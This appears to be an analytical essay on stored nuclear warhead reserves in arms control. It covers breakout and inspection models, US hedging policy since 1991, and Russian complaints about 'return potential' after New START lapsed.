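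A stored warhead can't be used until it is mounted on a missile, so an attacker can destroy the warhead, the missile or the means of carrying one to the other. Ford compared this with an armed missile on a submarine at sea, which an enemy can stop only by destroying the missile or finding and sinking the submarine. If a country relies on rebuilding its weapons, an enemy could also strike assembly plants, stores of components and the communications that link them. Several writers Ford cites thought conventional weapons might be enough for such strikes.

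Inspection adds to the danger because it can reveal where to attack. Schelling noted that a state cannot keep the location of its stored warheads secret if it opens the site to inspectors. Perkovich and Acton found the same problem in Schell's plan. Schell wanted countries to scatter their weapons plants if rearmament began, so that an enemy could not destroy them, but he also wanted intrusive inspections beforehand. An enemy that learned the plants' locations from those inspections could attack before the plants were scattered.

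In a crisis, this vulnerability would give both sides a reason to act early, even if neither had planned a breakout. The owner of a reserve would want to move its warheads out of storage before an attack. A rival that saw the lorries arrive might think it had one last chance to destroy the warheads while they were still together.

Drell and Jeanloz thought the problem was manageable. They argued that a country could use modern tunnelling to bury the parts of its rebuilding system deep underground at many sites. Ford doubted this would be enough, because the parts would still have to work together after an attack. Intact warhead components in one mountain would be of little use if the country could no longer assemble them or get them to a missile.

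Vulnerable storage is most dangerous when the reserve is all that a country has. A state that also has survivable warheads in service is much safer, because its submarines at sea could still retaliate if a rival destroyed its storehouses. The attack would bring the rival little benefit and enormous risk.

### The people who keep the reserve

A reserve needs staff, budgets and laboratories, and Harald Müller objected to permanent virtual arsenals partly because of how the people running them would behave. In an essay that accompanies Perkovich and Acton's study, he predicted that these "arsenal-keepers" would ask for more resources, encourage the competition in readiness and probably favour a return to real weapons. He also thought that governments that constantly prepared for each other's cheating would go on seeing war between them as possible, and he did not believe that the trust needed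 for abolition could grow under those conditions. He thought the risk of a first strike might be greater than during the Cold War if each government suspected the other of being slightly closer to a usable weapon.

Perkovich and Acton also expected the weapons laboratories and their political patrons to defend their facilities, whatever the strategic merits. In a democracy, opposition parties could also easily accuse a government of leaving the country defenceless if it gave up the ability to rearm. Perkovich and Acton thought it was no coincidence that South Africa, the only country to have eliminated nuclear weapons it built itself, did so in secret.

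Müller wanted a clear plan for dismantling virtual arsenals, even if they were only a temporary stage. His objection matters most to people whose goal is abolition. A government that only wants a lower limit may find the institutions that maintain these arsenals useful, because a laboratory that would fight a plan to close it may accept cuts that keep it open. A country that refuses the cuts also keeps these institutions, and has more weapons for them to maintain.

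### What remains after destruction

Destroying their reserves would not necessarily let states escape a rearmament race. Schelling did not think a world without the capacity to build nuclear weapons was possible. He pointed out that in 1939 no country had a nuclear weapon or knew how to make one, yet the United States invented the bomb and used it before the war ended. He preferred to describe a country's nuclear status as a schedule of how many weapons it could have by when. Switzerland, he joked, does not really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Destroying a reserve makes the dates on that schedule later, but the country can still rearm.

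Knowledge of the weapons would outlast the reserve, though some of it would fade. Perkovich and Acton noted that people can't learn certain skills from a manual, such as machining components to the required quality. Later generations would have to rediscover these skills, but only after the last experienced designers and workers had died.

A slower race would give other countries more time to notice it, negotiate and prepare a response, but it could also give the winner a longer monopoly. If one country is 10 per cent faster than its rival, it finishes three days ahead in a 30-day race and more than three months ahead in a three-year race. Schelling's fear therefore applies to a world without reserves as well. His conclusion was about nuclear weapons in service, where he thought drastic reductions made sense but opposed going to zero.

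## What decides which effect is stronger?

A reserve can reassure its owner and alarm its rival at the same time. Whether it helps an agreement depends on which effect is larger. Two small models illustrate why the answer varies, using round numbers that don't describe any real country.

### Whether a state signs

Imagine a state that is deciding whether to sign an agreement to cut its arms. Let p be its confidence that the rival will comply, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let B be what the state gains if both comply, compared with having no agreement, and let L be what it loses if it complies and the rival cheats. On average, signing is worth pB − (1 − p)L. The state signs if this is zero or more, which is the same as requiring

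p ≥ L / (L + B)

If B is 1 and L is 9, the state needs a confidence of at least 0.90. A reserve would let it rearm after a betrayal, so it would lose less, as Jervis's reasoning about cooperation would suggest. If the reserve cuts L to 3, the state needs a confidence of only 0.75. A state whose confidence is 0.80 would therefore refuse the agreement without a reserve and sign it with one.

The rival will probably want a reserve too. If seeing the rival's stored warheads lowers the state's confidence from 0.80 to 0.70, below the 0.75 threshold, the state refuses again.

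| Who has a reserve | Confidence p | Loss L | Confidence needed | Average value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |
| This state only | 0.80 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| Both | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| The rival only | 0.70 | 9 | 0.90 | −2.0 |

A reserve held by only one state is a poor basis for an agreement, because both states must sign. The state with the reserve is willing to sign, but the other is worse off than if neither had one.

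When both states have reserves, the outcome depends on how far confidence falls. A state's own reserve can raise its confidence, because the rival has less to gain by cheating. If this brought p back from 0.70 to 0.76, both states would sign. But the rival's reserve can also make the agreement less valuable, since its stored warheads remain a threat. If B fell from 1 to 0.6 while L stayed at 3, the state would need a confidence of 0.83, so it would refuse at 0.80 even though it trusted its rival as much as before.

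The formula also gives the largest loss a state can accept. At a confidence of 0.90, a state can risk losing nine times what it stands to gain. At 0.80 it can risk four times the gain, and at 0.50 only as much as it stands to gain. A modest reserve may therefore be enough for states that almost trust each other, but hostile states may need one large enough to frighten the other side.

### Open breakout

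The other model describes a race after the agreement breaks down. Two states each have N warheads in service, the agreed limit, and each can return r stored warheads to service every month. One state, the cheat, openly starts doing so. The victim needs d months to notice, decide and begin, then returns its own warheads at the same rate.

When the victim begins, the cheat has N + rd warheads and the victim still has N. The cheat's advantage is then at its peak, a ratio of

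1 + rd/N

If the cheat adds 50 warheads a month from its reserve (r) and the victim's delay is three months (d), the cheat gains a lead of 150 warheads. With a limit of 1,500, the peak ratio is 1.10, so the cheat is 10 per cent ahead. With a limit of 100 and the same reserve, speed and delay, the ratio is 2.50.

If neither state had a reserve, the cheat would have to make new warheads. At five a month, it would have only 15 more than the victim after three months. With a limit of 100, that is a ratio of 1.15. Reserves therefore make an open breakout more dangerous, and the difference is much greater at low limits.

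If both states have equal reserves, the advantage from cheating is temporary. Suppose each has 100 warheads in service and 300 in storage. After three months, the cheat has 250 in service and the victim still has 100. After six months, the cheat has emptied its store and has 400, while the victim has 250. After nine months, both have 400. Unequal reserves can make the advantage last for years. In the table below, a state with a reserve stops adding warheads when its store is empty, and a state without one makes five warheads a month.

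| Who has a reserve of 300 | Peak ratio, limit 1,500 | Peak ratio, limit 100 | When the victim catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.01 | 1.15 | Not while both build at the same rate |
| Both | 1.10 | 2.50 | After 9 months |
| The cheat only | 1.19 | 3.48 | After 63 months |
| The victim only | 1.01 | 1.15 | About 10 days after it responds |

A small reserve also limits the lead a cheater can gain. If each side had only 20 stored warheads, deploying them all would give the cheater a lead of at most 120 to 100, however slowly the victim responded.

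### A hidden cache

A state might instead hide 100 warheads before inspectors count its arsenal and reveal them later. Under a limit of 100, it would then have 200 warheads to the victim's 100. If the cheater added no more, a victim that could return 50 stored warheads a month to service would take two months to catch up, while one that had to make five new warheads a month would take 20. Stored warheads make an open breakout worse, but after hidden cheating they would let the victim catch up 18 months sooner.

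This comparison makes the reserve look more useful than it is, because a cheat that had revealed its cache would probably empty its declared store as well. If both states had 300 warheads in storage and the victim took three months to respond, the cheat would at first lead by 350 warheads to 100. Once both stores were empty, it would lead by 500 to 400, a ratio of 1.25, compared with 2.00 when it revealed its cache. So the victim's reserve helps in the end, provided the victim survives the first few months.

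Governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reserves. A government that is sure of the inspectors' count but fears a sudden withdrawal would prefer both sides to destroy their surplus, while one that doubts the count has more reason to want a reserve of its own.

### Why lower limits need better inspection

A lower limit makes both kinds of cheating more serious because, as Kahn argued, a violation's significance depends on its size relative to existing forces. Ford connected this with the Nitze-Baker standard, an American test under which verification is effective if it reveals militarily significant violations in time to respond. By that test, inspectors must be able to find smaller violations when an agreement allows fewer warheads.

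In the race model, suppose the two states want to keep the peak ratio at 1.10 while they lower the limit from 1,500 warheads to 100. The lead a cheat can gain, rd, must then fall from 150 warheads to ten. The states could slow their reserves from 50 warheads a month to about three, or learn to respond in six days rather than three months. Slowing the reserves limits a cheat's lead, but it also delays the victim's recovery if the cheat has hidden warheads. At that slower rate, a reserve would need about 30 months to match a hidden cache of 100. Better inspection reduces both dangers, because it shortens the victim's delay and limits how much a cheat can hide.

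Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, argued in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that states could safely reduce their forces further if inspection was more extensive. A complete ban on missiles would need more assurance about small hidden forces than an agreement that let each side keep many missiles.

Wiesner thought the main technical obstacle was that nobody could be sure how much nuclear material a country had already made. He cited an estimate that inspectors relying on physical evidence alone would be uncertain by 50 to 500 large weapons. That is 3 to 33 per cent of a permitted force of 1,500, but between half and five times a permitted force of 100. Wiesner hoped that interviews with the people involved would narrow the range, and he wanted separate controls on missiles so that a country that cheated would have to hide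 missiles as well as warheads.

He also pointed out that inspectors need not find every hidden missile, since finding one would expose the cheating. This works well against large violations. Suppose a state hides missiles at separate sites, and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding each. If it hides 50, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it hides five, the chance is only 23 per cent, yet five missiles are 10 per cent of a permitted force of 50, the same share as 50 missiles in a force of 500. To have a 92 per cent chance of catching a state that hides five, inspectors would need a 40 per cent chance of finding each missile. Hidden warheads are harder still to detect, because a state can put many of them in one building.

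Governments disagreed about how quickly they would detect a violation (d in the race model). According to Wiesner, Western officials feared that after complete disarmament a state could build a dangerous nuclear force before others reacted. The Soviets expected others to notice and respond before the force grew very large.

The Soviet Union also feared that inspectors would act as spies, since keeping the location of its forces secret helped protect them. Wiesner therefore wanted to begin with fairly large forces and modest inspection, and to cut the forces as inspection improved. As an illustration, he suggested that each side might start with 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons. Surplus arms could at first go to depots under international supervision, and their owners could take them back if later agreements failed. Once the participants had shown good faith, they would destroy these arms.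 That order makes sense in the race model as long as the destruction keeps pace with the cuts, because the reserve is then largest when the limit is high and a sudden lead matters least, and it is gone before the limit becomes very low.

### When a lead is worth having

A cheat may be unable to do much with a ratio of 2.50. Wiesner considered an attack on 200 missiles in strong concrete shelters, assuming that half the attacker's missiles would land within a mile of their targets. He calculated that the attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of leaving no more than ten intact. That is a ratio of five to one, so a cheat with two and a half times its victim's force could not have disarmed it. Wiesner warned that such results depend heavily on accuracy, and missiles have become far more accurate since 1960. The reasoning still holds for forces that an enemy cannot easily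 find or destroy, such as submarines at sea.

The victim's reserve must also survive an attack. If the rival could destroy the storehouses, the victim's loss in the trust model rises from 3 back to 9, and it has no reason to sign. A vulnerable reserve can still frighten the rival, because its owner might use it to break out first.

Kahn wrote in his own essay for Daedalus that after an agreement collapsed, one side might be ahead because it had hidden arms or could rearm faster. That side might attack its opponent to end the race for good, and might even see this as a public service. The temptation would be strongest soon after the collapse, while both forces were still small and a failed attack would have less severe consequences. Kahn complained that most writers studied the moment an agreement broke down and neglected the next year or two. In the race model, that dangerous period lasts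 nine months if both sides have equal reserves and more than five years if only the cheat has a reserve.

### Six conditions to look for

The models and these arguments give six conditions that can be checked against real agreements.

| Condition | What to ask | A reserve is safer if | A reserve is more dangerous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the limit | How large is the reserve compared with the permitted force? | It is a small fraction | It is as large or larger |
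| Speed | How much could return to service before others respond? | Very little | Enough to change the balance |
| Symmetry | Do both sides have similar reserves and similar speeds? | They are roughly equal | One side has most of the capacity |
| Detection | How soon would others notice a breakout, and how much could a state hide? | Within days, and very little | After months, and a great deal |
| Survivability | Could an attack destroy the reserve or the forces in service? | Both would survive | Either is easy to destroy |
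| Prize for being first | What could a state do with a temporary lead? | Hardly anything | Disarm or coerce its rival |

A reserve too small and slow to frighten the rival may also be useless as insurance. If it is tiny and takes years to prepare, it will not make the owner more willing to sign an agreement. The best size and speed lie between that extreme and a reserve large and fast enough to alarm the rival, and they depend on how much a cheating party could hide.

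Some of these conditions can offset others. A prompt response can make up for a reserve that deploys quickly, because the cheat's lead is its deployment rate multiplied by the time its rival takes to respond. If both sides have enough survivable weapons in service, even a large reserve, far bigger than the rival's, may bring little advantage. Poor detection is harder to offset because it gives each state more reason both to want a reserve and to fear its rival's.

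### What the models leave out

The race model treats the limit, the speed of the reserve and the delay as fixed, although governments choose all three. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) presents a fuller model, in which two countries decide how much to spend on missiles and how much to consume. It includes the time missiles take to reach their targets and each side's uncertainty about which enemy silos are already empty. Under its assumptions, the two arsenals settle at a stable level if each country takes the other's forces as given. The paper also cites earlier work that puts this stability in doubt if governments use the pace of a rival's build-up to forecast its future size. The model has no reserves, but a rival's stored warheads give a government an obvious reason to make such forecasts.

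Both small models also include only two countries. If a country with 100 warheads faced two rivals with the same limit and reserve, and both broke out together, it would be outnumbered 500 to 100 after three months. Jonathan Schell expected the nuclear balance to be no more complex after abolition than during the Cold War. Ford thought this unlikely, because many countries would have to guard against one another's ability to rearm, and perhaps against several countries rearming together.

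Missile defences are missing too. If a cheating country could intercept 50 warheads, it would barely reduce retaliation from a victim with 1,500, but it could halve retaliation from a victim with 100. Wiesner wanted agreements to prohibit highly effective defences. Harald Müller suggested keeping each country's defences well below the combined missile forces of all the others, which would work only if the others were willing to act together.

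Warhead counts are also a poor guide to how a war would go. In *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, Blair, Esin and colleagues (2011) simulated nuclear exchanges between the United States and Russia after both had reduced their forces and taken them off alert. They used Monte Carlo methods, running a model many times with chance deciding the uncertain events, and included limited missile defences. Unlike the race model, which measures only the lead, such a simulation can test survivability directly.

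The trust model assumes a single decision, but states can cut in stages and learn as they go. Suppose the state with no reserve and a confidence of 0.80 tries a tenth of the agreement first. It would gain 0.1 if the rival complied and lose 0.9 if the rival cheated, for an average loss of 0.1. But if the rival's compliance raised the state's confidence to 0.95, accepting the rest of the agreement would then be worth 0.45 to it. There is an 80 per cent chance of getting that far, so the whole plan is worth about 0.26, and the state should begin even without a reserve. This calculation could be wrong if the rival complies with the small step in order to cheat on the large one.

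## Did the United States reserve make cuts possible after 1991?

The United States has cut its nuclear stockpile by about four-fifths since 1991 while keeping a large reserve. Officials under three presidents argued that stored warheads, or factories that could replace them, made lower numbers safe. These officials knew the planning firsthand, but they were also defending a policy. If they were right, the United States would have kept more warheads in service or cut them later if it had not had the reserve.

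Their testimony and the order of events make it likely that the reserve helped reduce the number of deployed warheads. Nobody can say by how much, because no comparison separates its effect from that of the end of the Cold War. The evidence that it helped reduce the total number of warheads is weaker, because officials also used the need for insurance as a reason to make cuts slowly.

### Two bursts of cuts

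The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives yearly totals that combine deployed and reserve warheads and leave out retired ones. Other sources break down the total for some years. In the table, "strategic" warheads are those for long-range missiles and bombers, not shorter-range tactical weapons.

| Year | Deployed | Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
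| 1991 | – | – | 19,008 |
| 1994 | – | – | 10,979 |
| 2002 | About 6,000 (strategic only) | Under 4,500 | 10,457 |
| 2010 | – | – | 5,066 |
| About 2014 | About 2,100 | About 2,500 | About 4,650 |
| 2018 | At most 1,550 (strategic, by treaty count) | – | 3,785 |
| 2026 | About 1,770 | About 1,930 | About 3,700 |

A dash means the official release gives only the total. The deployed figure for 2002 comes from U.S. Senate hearings on a treaty with Russia. Subtracting it from the total overstates the reserve, because several hundred tactical weapons were also deployed. Péczeli gave the split for about 2014 in her essay for the Federation of American Scientists. The figure for 2018 is the limit that took effect that year under New START, another US-Russian treaty. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the latest total and deployed force.

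The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* points out that most of the reduction came in two bursts, one under each President Bush. The stockpile fell by about 7,500 warheads between 1991 and 1993, and by about 4,300 between 2003 and 2007. From 1994 to 2002, when the reserve was declared policy, it fell by only 522, and in one year it rose by 107. It has barely changed since 2018.

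The reserve contributed little to the first wave of cuts. Many of the weapons cut were tactical, and the United States has since dismantled nearly all the tactical weapons it retired, so it was not relying on them as a hedge, although it kept many plutonium cores.

The total stockpile stayed nearly flat after 1994, as one would expect if the United States was moving warheads into storage. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the country had cut its arsenal to around 7,000 warheads during the 1990s, far below the total stockpile. Technicians dismantled more than 6,200 warheads between 1994 and 2002, but most of these must have left the stockpile earlier, since the total hardly fell.

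### Lead and hedge

In October 1993 the Defense Department began a Nuclear Posture Review, a study of which nuclear forces the country needed and why. Defense Secretary William Perry announced the results in September 1994. *U.S. Adopting New Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Carey, 1994) reports that Perry said the United States would lead further reductions but limit them to keep a "hedge against the reversal of reform in Russia."

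Officials later called this policy "lead and hedge." The United States would take the lead in reducing its deployed forces while keeping a significant number of warheads in storage, along with missiles and bombers that had room for them. President Clinton had approved the force the day before Perry spoke, in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-30* (1994), on the understanding that it would preserve the flexibility to "reconstitute or reduce further." Briefing slides from the Department of Defense (1994) listed land-based missiles as a "significant upload hedge."

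The same officials adopted the cuts and the reserve together, but the reserve did not determine the size of the cuts. They planned to have about 3,500 strategic warheads by 2003, which was the limit in START II, a treaty the United States had already negotiated with Russia. In the review, officials decided how to carry out a cut that the United States had already accepted, so the joint adoption is weaker evidence for the reassurance argument than it looks.

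The need to hedge also became an argument against deeper cuts. Nukestrat's *The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review* (2005), by the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, recounts a press report that Ashton Carter, a co-chair of the review, had proposed deploying only 1,550 warheads, all on ten submarines. His plan would have scrapped the land-based missiles and ended the bombers' nuclear role. The armed services protested to the Joint Staff, and opponents in Congress wrote to the president. Admiral Henry Chiles, who commanded the strategic nuclear forces, then asked his advisers to write their own paper.

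The advisers centred their plan on hedging against an uncertain future in Russia, according to Nukestrat's *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994*. They wanted enough forces to match Russia's and to be ready to respond if its politics changed quickly, and they warned against cutting too far too fast. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Chiles that he valued their view on hedging. Kristensen thought the paper had strongly influenced the result.

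John Deutch, Perry's deputy, gave a similar reason in public. He argued that a hostile government in Moscow would struggle to rebuild the Soviet Union's conventional army but could rebuild warheads more cheaply and quickly, so the United States could not safely cut too fast. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Clinton's decision essentially postponed new arms reduction talks indefinitely.

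The armed services may have accepted 3,500 warheads only because they could keep others in storage. If so, the reserve helped make that cut possible, even though it also justified refusing deeper ones. But Kristensen's account does not show that the services would have fought START II without a reserve. Carter's plan also threatened two of the three parts of the nuclear force and the programmes that paid for them, so the services had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to insurance.

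By 1998 Russia had still not ratified START II. In a second directive, Clinton ordered the United States to stay essentially at the higher START I levels until START II took effect. Even with the reserve, he was not willing to make the deeper cuts without Russia.

The directive also set conditions for going below START II's limits. Clinton wanted to cap deployed strategic warheads at 2,000 to 2,500, but he required tighter constraints on Russia's ability to rebuild its forces quickly. American negotiators were to seek the closure or conversion of two or three of Russia's four known warhead assembly plants and the monitored dismantlement of 500 to 1,000 warheads. Washington thought its own capacity to rebuild made reductions easier, even though it saw the same capacity in Russia as an obstacle.

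### The responsive force

President George W. Bush announced a much deeper cut in November 2001, to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads over ten years. His administration's Nuclear Posture Review divided the strategic arsenal into an "operationally deployed" force, which would be ready at once or within days, and a "responsive force" of stored warheads that could be added to it over weeks to years.

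Feith (2002) made the most direct official statement of the reassurance claim in *Under Secretary of Defense Douglas Feith, February 14*. He told senators that the ability to rebuild provided by the responsive force "allows significant reduction" in deployed warheads. He also defended keeping many of the removed warheads, arguing that a government could safely destroy them all only if it could predict the future well enough to avoid surprises.

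In the same testimony, however, Feith said that "the new relationship" with Russia made such cuts possible. American planners no longer counted a war with Russia among the immediate dangers that the deployed force had to meet. Feith gave missile defences and better non-nuclear weapons as another reason for cutting, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Report* (2002) made the same point in its foreword. His testimony therefore supports the view that the reserve contributed, but he did not say how much each cause mattered or what the administration would have done without the stored warheads.

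Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put more weight on technical faults. In testimony reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rumsfeld and Russia*, he said the reason to keep some of the removed warheads was to have spares if a safety or reliability problem appeared. He thought recovering some production capabilities might take most of a decade. He saw no reason to redeploy the warheads unless the world changed dramatically, such as through the sudden rise of a rival as strong as the Soviet Union.

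Feith's purpose fits the reassurance argument better than Rumsfeld's. A government worried about faulty warheads would want spares whether or not it trusted its rival. Spares could still help it deploy fewer weapons, since it would need fewer in service to cover for a failure, but they would not be evidence that it feared being caught disarmed.

The order of decisions also complicates Feith's claim. Bush had already announced the new deployed level when J. D. Crouch, a Pentagon official, briefed reporters on the review. According to the Arms Control Association, Crouch said there were still "no final decisions" on how many warheads to store. The administration had therefore chosen how many warheads to deploy before it settled the size of the reserve that was supposed to make that number safe. It may have needed to know only that it could keep some warheads in reserve.

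Bush then signed the Moscow Treaty with Russia, which limited deployed strategic warheads but not stored ones. Payne and Schneider (2025), former Pentagon officials who favour loading more warheads today, argue in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* that the treaty also deliberately left missiles and bombers unlimited so that the United States could respond quickly if relations worsened. The terms fit the reassurance argument closely, since the United States accepted a much lower limit on deployed warheads while keeping its spare warheads and room for them on its missiles and bombers. But the administration also preferred this kind of agreement, and it never had to choose between a stricter treaty and no cut at all.

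The United States retired warheads as well as moving them into storage. Between 2002 and about 2014, the number of deployed strategic warheads fell by about 4,100, while the total stockpile fell by about 5,800. Even if every warhead removed from a missile or bomber first went into the reserve, the United States retired many more from storage than it added.

Ford told the Nagasaki conference in August 2007 that the United States was speeding up dismantlement but needed "for now, at least" to keep some removed warheads as insurance. The stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads that fiscal year, its largest annual drop since 1993, and the number dismantled rose from 253 to 545.

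### Factories in place of warheads

Officials hoped that a responsive infrastructure would let them shrink the reserve itself. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration expected restored factories and laboratories to let the United States "begin to shift away" from storing large numbers of warheads against technical faults. In another passage that Boyd quotes, it applied the same reasoning to future threats from other countries. Andrew Weber, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators in 2013 that with such an infrastructure the country could meet both dangers with a substantially smaller stockpile.

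Boyd looked for the reasoning behind this claim and concluded that it did not seem to rest on "any rigorous analysis or historical analog." He found that officials could not agree on what "responsive" meant. One government plan defined it as understanding needs and having the capability to meet them with defined capabilities. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos scientist, acknowledged there was no consensus on how quickly the United States should be able to rebuild warheads or how many it might need.

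Boyd thought the deadlines officials had set were unrealistic. One goal was to adapt an existing warhead to a new mission within 18 months, but adapting the B61 bomb had taken almost two years in the mid-1990s, when the weapons complex was in better condition. He also doubted that a faster complex would be fast enough for a crisis. Germany and the Soviet Union went from a non-aggression pact to all-out war in about 20 months, less time than officials allowed for a new warhead.

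The dates support his scepticism. The stockpile halved between 2002 and 2010, although the United States still had no large plutonium-core factory. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said there was "absolutely no way" to reduce the stockpile and keep a credible deterrent without testing or modernization. Over the next ten years the United States cut the stockpile by another 28 per cent, conducted no nuclear tests and deferred major new facilities. Boyd wondered whether anyone who had agreed with Gates would now say that the deterrent had begun to lose credibility.

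The United States refurbished existing warheads in those years, so Gates could say that some modernization had taken place. But these cuts did not require a fully responsive infrastructure, though the expectation of having one later might have made the cuts easier to defend. Boyd suspected that both the Bush and Obama administrations had used the idea partly as political cover.

### The price of the Senate's consent

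New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the same number Carter had reportedly proposed for his submarines 16 years earlier. Ratification required the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so Obama needed Republican support. According to Boyd, congressional Republicans obtained a pledge to modernize the nuclear weapons complex in exchange for ratification.

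This is some of the clearest evidence that a form of insurance helped an agreement, because the people whose consent was needed asked for money for production and laboratories and were promised it. The treaty made the stored warheads less useful. Payne and Schneider complain that it reduced the potential size of the responsive force, and they calculate that the United States could add only 131 warheads to its missiles without exceeding the limit. Republicans who cared about insurance may have accepted less room to add warheads to missiles in return for more capacity to build them.

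Boyd suggested that the senators may also have hoped to attach a high price to any future cuts, or to protect the nuclear establishment at a time of enthusiasm for abolition. A senator who wanted spending on weapons laboratories could have made the same bargain without fearing Russian cheating. The exchange shows that modernization money had value in the negotiation, but not why each senator wanted it or whether the treaty would have failed without it.

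The government also struggled to keep its promise. By 2014 it had deferred a new plutonium facility at Los Alamos, and Boyd estimated that the country would be able to make at most 20 cores a year within five years, against a long-term requirement of 50 to 80. The treaty still stayed in force. The promise had helped to secure the Senate's consent before anyone knew whether the factories would be built.

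### Waiting for the factories

Once officials had linked smaller reserves to new factories, they could also delay cutting the reserve until the factories were ready. The 2010 review acknowledged that the United States already had more stored warheads than it needed. Yet Péczeli found that government documents made further cuts depend on stable international relations, new factories and completed warhead programmes.

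One of those programmes would have replaced the existing designs with three interchangeable missile warheads and two types of bomber weapon. The country would need fewer spares if designs could substitute for one another, but the official schedule did not expect the reserve to start shrinking as a result until the mid-2030s. Some of the plants were already behind schedule. Péczeli concluded that these conditions made significant reductions unlikely for at least another 15 years.

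She saw no good reason to wait. If the deployed force kept shrinking, she argued, the United States would need fewer spares, and if negotiations stalled because the two sides' forces were unequal, the large reserve would be part of the problem. She noted that Obama could reduce it on his own authority, since the Senate's conditions on New START covered future agreements with other countries and did not explicitly forbid unilateral cuts to stored weapons.

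Her forecast was too pessimistic about the next few years. The reserve fell by more than a fifth, from about 2,500 warheads to 1,938 by 2024. But the total stockpile has been almost flat since 2018, as one would expect if the conditions were causing delay.

The warhead programmes may eventually deliver some of the promised reductions. In 2016 a former head of the navy's missile programme said that refurbishing the W76 submarine warhead would let the United States retire almost half of the W76s in its stockpile. A Pentagon official made a similar prediction for gravity bombs. The navy's refurbishment was complete by 2021, but the Federation of American Scientists could not see the promised drop in the totals, though the government may have retired the surplus warheads gradually during the work.

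Boyd argued that leaders had trapped themselves by making cuts conditional on modernization. They could not drop the condition without seeming to weaken the deterrent, and they had no realistic way to ensure the factories were built.

### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

The end of the Cold War clearly explains the cuts of 1991 to 1993 better than the reserve does. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States no longer needed thousands of tactical weapons to fight its army. Feith's testimony suggests that better relations also mattered in 2002, because planners could aim for lower numbers when they were no longer planning for an immediate war with Russia.

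Better relations do not explain the whole pattern, though. The total hardly changed between 1994 and 2002, when Russia was weak and relations were far better than during the Cold War. Clinton's decision to wait for Russia to ratify START II explains part of the delay, and the policy of storing warheads explains more. The end of the Cold War made reductions possible, but governments decided when to make them and what to do with the surplus.

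The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) argues that arms control treaties allowed the United States and Russia to make enormous reductions. Treaties limited deployed strategic warheads, but none required the United States to halve its total stockpile, as it did between 2002 and 2010. Feith argued that old-fashioned negotiations would have slowed the reductions, because each side would have kept unwanted weapons as bargaining chips.

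A fair test would compare two countries in the same position, one with a reserve and one without. Russia is the closest example of a country without one. Péczeli reported that it had no comparable store of spare warheads, and Feith expected its forces to fall by about two-thirds over the following decade, much like America's. But Russia had working factories as insurance, and its forces were shrinking partly because its missiles were wearing out. We therefore cannot infer from its reductions what a secure and wealthy country would have done without any hedge.

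The United States has cut its tactical nuclear weapons by more than 90 per cent since 1991, mostly by retiring and dismantling them, so it was willing to make a very deep cut without storing most of the surplus. But it had lost its main use for these weapons, whereas it still wanted strategic warheads to deter Russia. A reserve is most likely to have mattered for weapons that officials thought they might need again, and the United States never tried to cut those deeply without one.

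## Did the reserve feed Russian mistrust, and has a race followed?

Russian officials use the term *return potential* for the United States' ability to redeploy warheads it has removed from its missiles and bombers. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and in July a Russian envoy blamed return potential for its end.

There are signs that return potential, the ability to redeploy stored warheads, worried Moscow, but little evidence that it caused the breakdown in arms control. The war in Ukraine, missile defence and China's growing arsenal explain more of the breakdown. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that either the United States or Russia had begun to load stored warheads back onto missiles, although either could easily have done so at sea without being noticed.

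### The complaint about return potential

In Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on aims for a third START treaty. One aim was to make deep cuts harder to undo, partly by preventing a rapid increase in the number of warheads. This suited both governments, since Washington also wanted to limit Russia's ability to rebuild its forces. They never concluded the treaty, and later treaties did not limit stored warheads.

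New START dealt with part of the problem by limiting each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, negotiators included the limit on non-deployed launchers to prevent a breakout. But the treaty still let each side leave empty places on its missiles and keep the warheads to fill them.

Russia also doubted that the American reductions in launchers were permanent. To meet the limits, the US Navy sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, and the air force modified dozens of B-52 bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons. According to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, Russian officials thought the changes to the tubes were too slight and worried about whether they could regularly check that the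 navy had not reversed them. They had some reason to worry. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, said in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) that the tube conversion had looked fairly reversible when he last examined it.

Russia's public objections focused less on the stored warheads than on missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and weapons in space, so Péczeli called the reserve a "hidden" issue in her essay for the Federation of American Scientists. She expected it to feed Russian fears of losing parity. That was an outside analyst's inference about Russian thinking, which is weaker evidence than testimony from Russian planners would be.

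In July 2026, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's permanent representative to the UN in Geneva, said that New START had lapsed because of Washington's position, and that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability." The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). The phrase is probably a translation of the Russian term for return potential.

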